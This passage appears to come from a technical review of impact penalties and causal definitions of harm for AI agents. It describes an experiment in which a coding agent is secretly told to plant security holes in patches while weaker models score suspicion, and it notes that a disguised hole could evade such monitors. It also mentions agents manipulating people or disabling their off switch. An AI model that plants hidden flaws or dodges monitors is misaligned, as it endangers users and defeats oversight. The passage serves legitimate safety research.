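Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, each failure raises the weight by 0.285 and each success lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen successes cancel one failure, so the weight holds steady at one failure in twenty actions. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run failure rate is at most $\alpha$, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline action is always harmless, that the overseers always score other actions differently from it, and that the system learns of each failure.

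Their main experiment used 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each, with high, medium and low effort, and the low-effort patch was the baseline action. Half the time, the researchers secretly told the agent to put a security hole in the high-effort patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored how suspicious each patch looked, and each copy saw only four other files from the project.

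| Selection rule | Patches with a planted hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, $\alpha = 0.20$ | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the high-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The failure rate followed the target closely, but with a 5% target the agent solved only about half of the problems that the unrestricted agent solved.

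A second experiment compared the method with AUP at a fixed weight. An agent crossed a grid where animals were common in summer and scarce in winter, and it harmed any animals in a square it entered. Over 70 steps in summer, the fixed-weight agent did more harm than the calibrated agent (88 against 61) and stood still for longer at a stretch. In winter it did less harm (19 against 55), but it once waited for 33 steps in a row and visited only 19 squares, while the calibrated agent visited 36.

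The formula still compares two actions from the same state, so it has the form of a test for dependence on one action. On the contrastive view, it concerns the effect of $a$ rather than $a_0$. But it now compares scores, so what the penalty measures depends on what the overseers score. If they predict results, the penalty measures how the predicted results depend on the choice of action. The overseers in the software experiment judged appearances, so a well-disguised hole might add nothing to the penalty. A patch that looked much cleaner than the low-effort one would have a large penalty, because the formula takes absolute values, and here there is no off switch to justify penalizing an improvement. If the overseers were told to score whether an action leads to harm through a connected chain of events, the same formula would come closer to measuring production.

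The failure rate in the calibration step more clearly measures harms that depend on the agent's choice. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline action never causes a loss, so the agent could have avoided every loss the system counts by choosing that action. This assumption rules out the backup case, in which the harm would have happened anyway. A second test, on text-based adventure games, allows for situations with no harmless option. It defines the loss as the number of ethical violations the agent's choice involves minus the smallest number among the available options. If every option involves one violation, the loss is zero whichever the agent picks.

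## Penalties that depend on the route from action to outcome

None of the penalties described so far measures production. A better baseline or deviation measure would not change that, because $d(s_t; s'_t)$ compares two states regardless of how the world reached them.

### Why two states are not enough

In the backup case, a cat is leaping at a vase. In one history, the agent knocks the vase over just before the cat arrives. In another, the agent does nothing and the cat knocks the vase over in the same time step. Suppose both histories end in exactly the same state, with the agent, the cat and the broken pieces in the same places. The initial inaction baseline is also the same, because it depends only on the starting state and the number of steps. When the agent does nothing, the present state is the baseline state, so the penalty is zero. The penalty must therefore also be zero when the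 agent breaks the vase.

The stepwise baseline gives the same result if the two histories are identical up to the last action. The starting-state baseline gives a positive penalty, but the same one in both histories. The agent produces the breakage in only one history, but the formula's inputs are the same in both, so no choice of $d$, weights or summary function can make the penalties differ.

The argument fails if the state contains a record of the route. A camera may have filmed the vase falling, or the designer may add a variable for who broke it. Software agents often work where such records exist. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* lists financial ledgers, databases and messages to third parties among the things side effects can alter, and a ledger usually shows who made each entry. But someone has to decide what value the designer's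 variable should take in each case, and that decision is already a judgment about production.

The argument also applies only to one penalty at a time. A total over many steps can retain some information about the route from action to outcome. The stepwise total does so when it counts only losses, though it is still zero in the backup case.

### Structural causal models

To measure production more directly, a formula needs a description of the events between the action and the outcome. The usual tool is a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Each equation calculates the value of one variable from the values of its direct causes. To find what would have happened if a variable had a different value, we replace its equation with that value and recalculate the variables that depend on it.

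Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, use a model of this kind for Suzy and Billy's rocks. With the agent in Suzy's place and the cat in Billy's, the equations are

$$H = A, \qquad P = C \wedge \neg H, \qquad V = H \vee P$$

Here $A$ means that the agent swings its arm, $C$ that the cat leaps, $H$ that the arm hits the vase, $P$ that the cat's paw hits it, and $V$ that the vase breaks. The symbols $\wedge$, $\vee$ and $\neg$ stand for "and", "or" and "not". Under the equation for $P$, the paw hits the vase only if the arm has not already done so. In the actual case, $A$, $C$, $H$ and $V$ are true and $P$ is false. If we make $A$ false, $H$ becomes false, $P$ becomes true, and the vase still breaks.

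Lee and Bareinboim wanted a definition that counts Suzy's throw as a cause but does not count a switch that merely sends a current to the same lamp by a different circuit. On their definition, an event causes an outcome if some alternative to the event meets three conditions:

- Dependence: the outcome would not have happened if the alternative had replaced the event, perhaps together with changes to some other variables. Those variables must be ones that the alternative alone would leave unchanged, and no smaller set of changes may be enough to prevent the outcome.
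- Production: a path of direct causes leads from the event to the outcome. Every intermediate event on it changes when we make the changes above, and each is itself a cause of the outcome.
- Asymmetry: if the alternative had actually happened, it would not have met the dependence and production conditions for the same outcome.

The agent's swing meets all of these conditions. The vase would have survived if the agent had not swung and the cat had not leapt, but neither change alone would have saved it. We may change the leap because it does not depend on the swing. The arm's hit lies on the path from the swing to the breakage and is itself a cause. If the agent had kept still, the breakage would not have depended on its keeping still, because a swing would also have broken the vase, so asymmetry holds.

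The cat's leap fails the production condition. To make the breakage depend on the leap, we have to stop the arm from hitting the vase. If we then remove the leap, the paw does not hit the vase. It did not hit the vase in the actual events either, so this intermediate event has not changed.

The lamp switch fails the dependence condition. Flipping the switch changes both circuits, so we are not allowed to set either one separately, and the lamp lights whichever way the current goes.

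### When a backup looks like a switch

These verdicts rely on the intermediate events $H$ and $P$. Suppose we leave both out and treat the cat's leap as a fixed fact. The vase then breaks if the agent swings, and it also breaks if the agent does not:

$$V = A \vee \neg A$$

The lamp has the same equation once we leave out its circuits. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that, in this reduced model, any definition that doesn't count the switch as a cause can't count the swing as one either. To tell them apart, the model must include either intermediate events or an outcome variable that records how the outcome came about.

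Keeping the leap as a variable does not solve the problem. The equation becomes $V = A \vee (C \wedge \neg A)$, which is logically equivalent to $V = A \vee C$. The same equation describes two fires that each suffice to burn down a building, and the definition counts both fires as causes. It would therefore count the cat as a cause just as much as the agent, even though the cat's paw never touched the vase.

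An impact penalty is calculated from much the same information as the reduced model contains, the outcome with the agent's action and the outcome without it. Lee and Bareinboim do not discuss impact penalties, but their result suggests that a cleverer definition of causation would not fix a formula with only those two inputs.

The paper illustrates the other remedy, a more detailed outcome, with a file server to which two clients each send a file. Under one policy the server keeps the first file, under another the last, and under a third it merges them. If the outcome variable records whose content the server holds, then under the definition the cause is the first client, the last client or both, depending on the policy. If the variable records only that some file is there, both clients are causes under every policy.

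A backup that withdraws early is harder to handle. Suppose a person was about to break the vase but held back on seeing the agent swing. If that person's action is only a response to the swing, the case has the structure of a switch, and the swing does not count as a cause. Lee and Bareinboim suggest recording who broke the vase or using a legal doctrine that treats a voluntary act as a new starting point. The modeler would then hold the other person's act fixed as it actually occurred.

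Despite its name, productive actual causation differs from production in Hall's sense. It counts omissions and double prevention as causes, so the agent that lifts the box out of the ball's path causes the breakage. It is also not transitive. If a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker, the boulder does not cause the hiker's survival by this definition. A penalty built on it would apply in both the backup and removed-barrier cases.

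It would also take a lot of computation. Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm typically took less than a second in tests on random models with 20 yes-or-no variables, each with at most three direct causes. But an episode of reinforcement learning needs a new copy of each variable at every time step, so five variables over 20 steps become 100. The upper bound on the algorithm's running time also rises steeply with the length of the longest causal path, which tends to grow with the episode.

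### Whitelisting

In 2018, before attainable utility preservation, Alex Turner proposed a penalty on observed changes. The agent divides what it sees into objects and assigns probabilities to what kind of thing each object is. It has a whitelist of acceptable changes, learned from examples. If the probabilities for an object shift in a way that is not on the list, the penalty is proportional to the amount of probability that shifted. For example, if the probability that an object is a vase falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probability that it is a heap of shards rises by 0.8, the penalty is proportional to 0.8.

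The list can allow shards to become a vase without allowing a vase to become shards. Turner tested the method in 100 random grid worlds with simulated sensor noise. At moderate noise levels, the agent with a whitelist finished every world without a side effect, while an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases.

Whitelisting needs no baseline, and it penalizes the agent in the backup case, as a measure of production should. But it also penalizes the agent when a visitor breaks a vase in front of it, because the penalty depends on what changed, not who changed it. This gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things, and in the extreme to put them in some kind of protective stasis. Turner called this behavior "clinginess".

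One commenter suggested penalizing only unlisted changes that would not have happened by default. This would remove the penalty in the bystander case, but also in the backup case, since the cat would have smashed the vase anyway. The penalty would then again measure what depends on the agent.

Turner raised a different objection, that people respond to what an agent does. Suppose the agent moves a vase to the left and a person then decides to break it, which was possible only because of the move. A penalty that compares the outcome with a world in which the agent did nothing attributes the breakage to the agent. Turner's later scheme, which checks the agent's actions step by step, attributes it to the person, but that gives the agent a reason to manipulate people. Turner could not find a value-neutral way to distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one whose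 action someone merely responds to.

He guessed that a better solution might use something like the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a result among the members of a group. It considers every order in which the group could form and averages how much each member adds on joining. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to divide causal responsibility. In one example, two agents fail to brake before a crash, and their shares are 0.64 and 0.24.

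Sharing responsibility in this way does not by itself identify who produced the breakage. Suppose we score a group 1 if its members could have prevented the breakage by holding back, and 0 otherwise. In the backup case, neither the agent nor the cat could have prevented it alone, but together they could, so each gets a share of ½. In the removed-barrier case, either the agent or whoever rolled the ball could have prevented it alone, so each also gets ½. The agent therefore gets the same share whether it struck the vase or only lifted a box.

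### Path-specific objectives

Another approach is to choose in advance which causal paths may influence the agent's decisions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, designed it to remove any incentive for an agent to manipulate what they call delicate parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs. Rewards for such things are hard to write, and an agent could easily do harm by manipulating them on purpose.

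Let $Z$ be the delicate part of the state, $a$ the action under consideration, $\bar a$ a default action and $\pi$ the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. Up to a constant, the agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}$$

This is the total reward if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$, calculated as if the delicate state had developed as it would have after $\bar a$. The action can earn reward by any path that does not run through $Z$.

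In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1 | Reward 1 |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10 |
| Barge into the person | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, earning a total reward of 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. On that assumption, pushing gains nothing, so it takes the long way and earns 1.

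This differs from an impact penalty because the formula subtracts nothing when the agent puts someone in the river. Suppose the agent takes a random action one time in ten. If one of these actions accidentally knocks the person into the river, the agent then takes the short way, since the person no longer blocks the path. The fall depends on the agent, and the agent brought it about, but neither fact lowers the agent's objective. Farquhar and colleagues often consider this flexibility desirable, and they acknowledge that an agent with no incentive to influence the delicate state can still systematically affect it as a side effect.

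Researchers tested the path-specific objective in a simulated recommendation system, where users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. The researchers treated these interests as delicate. The objective slowed but did not stop the change in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations shifted those interests somewhat.

The method also needs a baseline. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule for how the delicate state usually develops, or freezing that state at a recorded value. These options resemble the inaction and starting-state baselines. The designer chooses the paths, and the formula then tests what depends on the action along those paths, compared with the default.

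### Two definitions of harm

Research on harm has gone further in combining a default with the route to an outcome. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson compare an action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$. In its simplest form, where a person's utility $U$ depends only on the outcome $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

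$Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the default action would have had, given what actually happened. The agent maximizes $U - \lambda h$, where $h$ has the form of an impact penalty that counts only losses and $\lambda$ is its weight.

The main example involves a disease from which half of untreated patients recover. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction. Both therefore have a recovery rate of 80%, and a penalty that averages the outcomes before subtracting, as attainable utility preservation does, gives them the same score. The harm formula instead compares each patient's outcome with that patient's outcome without treatment. The mild treatment has a harm of 0, and the risky one has a harm of 0.1 because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated.

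The basic formula gives 0.1, although the risky treatment kills 20% of patients, because half of those it kills would have died of the disease anyway (these are backup cases). A measure of production would count every patient the treatment kills and give 0.2, so the basic formula measures dependence.

The harm penalty also leaves out losses that would have happened anyway. In another example, Alice asks an AI assistant to manage a risky investment. The assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a clever trade that is certain to add $10. An agent that penalizes variance never chooses the trade, because the penalty includes the market's own ups and downs. An agent that penalizes harm makes the trade once $\lambda$ is above about 12.

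In the golf clubs case, Eve would have robbed Bob if Alice had not, so Alice's theft does no harm under the basic formula. Richens and colleagues instead use a path-specific version, which ignores the theft's effect on Eve. It compares what happened with a scenario in which Alice doesn't steal the clubs and Eve still does nothing. Bob keeps his clubs in that scenario, so Alice's theft counts as harm.

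The person applying the path-specific formula has to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues compare two stories with identical equations. In one, Alice steals \$1 from Bob before Eve can steal \$2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death. Richens and colleagues hold that Alice intuitively harms Bob in the robbery but not in the shooting, so they use the path-specific formula for the robbery and the basic one for the shooting. They see no contradiction because they consider these different kinds of harm, but the equations alone do not determine which kind matters.

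*A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, instead makes the route from act to outcome part of the definition of harm. An act harms someone if the outcome is worse for them than a default level of utility and the act is an actual cause of that outcome rather than a better outcome. The act is an actual cause if some alternative act would have led to the better outcome with certain other variables held at their actual values. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. The cannonball did not actually kill him, so the test allows us to hold that fact fixed. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

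Because the definition holds actual events fixed, it partly matches production: it counts a preempting cause even when the outcome does not depend on it. But each test still checks for dependence under special conditions. The definition can also count a failure to act as a cause, which Hall's production does not. The default utility adds no causal information and only sets how bad an outcome must be to count as harm. For example, if Batman decides not to give Robin some golf clubs, he does no harm as long as the default is that Robin has none.

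The two papers differ on a case in which a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence and injures Bob, its driver, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. The swerve caused his injury, so Beckers and colleagues call it a harm, though not a "strict" harm, because staying in lane would have been worse. Bob objects that the car should have alerted him. If the model includes that option, and he is right that he could have avoided both crashes, the harm is strict. Under the basic formula from Richens and colleagues, the swerve does no harm if staying in lane is the default action.

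Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can hide harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction, the measured harm is zero when following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues answer that "no treatment" is the right default for measuring harm in this case.

Richens and colleagues object in turn that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is not enough for harm. In their counterexample, an officer leaves a drowning soldier in a river, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. If we hold the second sharpshooter's inaction fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's choice counts as an actual cause of the death and therefore as a harm. Richens and colleagues think this is wrong because the soldier would have died either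 way.

Lee and Bareinboim's conditions can rule out the officer as a cause. A rescue attempt changes what both sharpshooters do, so we may not hold either one's action fixed. But the same restriction also rules out Alice, who stole the golf clubs, because her theft changes what Eve does. We can make Alice a cause again by giving Eve's plan its own variable, which the theft leaves unchanged. Giving the other sharpshooter's presence its own variable makes the officer a cause again too. Applying the conditions by hand suggests that the result in both cases depends on the choice of variables, and an AI agent would need a rule for choosing them.

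### The cost of measuring production

The table shows whether each measure counts the broken vase against the agent. For the harm measures, a broken vase is a loss to its owner, and the default is either that the agent does nothing or that the vase is whole.

| Measure | Backup | Removed barrier | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitelisting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Productive actual causation | Yes | Yes | No |
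| Harm against a default action, all paths | No | Yes | No |
| Harm against a default action, excluding paths through the cat or ball | Yes | No | No |
| Harm as an actual cause, with a default utility | Yes | Yes | No |
| Production in Hall's sense | Yes | No | No |

The results for the bystander assume that the only alternative to vacuuming is doing nothing. If the agent could have caught the vase, both measures based on actual causes would also count its failure to do so. In the averted case no vase breaks, so none of the measures counts a breakage.

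Path-specific harm matches production in this case only because we excluded paths through the ball. If the agent had thrown the ball at the vase, the same exclusion would mean no penalty for a breakage the agent produced. A designer would need a rule that includes paths through a ball the agent threw but excludes paths through a ball it merely stopped blocking. That rule would have to distinguish production from double prevention, which is what the penalty was supposed to do.

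Even a perfect measure of production would have a serious drawback as a penalty. In the backup case, the agent would be penalized for knocking the vase over but not for standing aside while the cat did it, so the penalty could change who breaks the vase without preventing the breakage. In the removed-barrier case, the agent would face no penalty for the breakage when it lifts the box, even though leaving the box in place would have saved the vase. For the same reason, an agent could remove guard rails, unlock cages or disable its own off switch without being penalized for what followed.

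Some designers might still want an agent to avoid doing damage itself, even when the damage is inevitable. The self-driving car example shows how this can lead to a worse outcome. Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. If staying in lane counts as doing nothing, a penalty on production alone would be 0.5 for swerving into the fence and zero for staying in lane and hitting the stationary car, which is worse for Bob.
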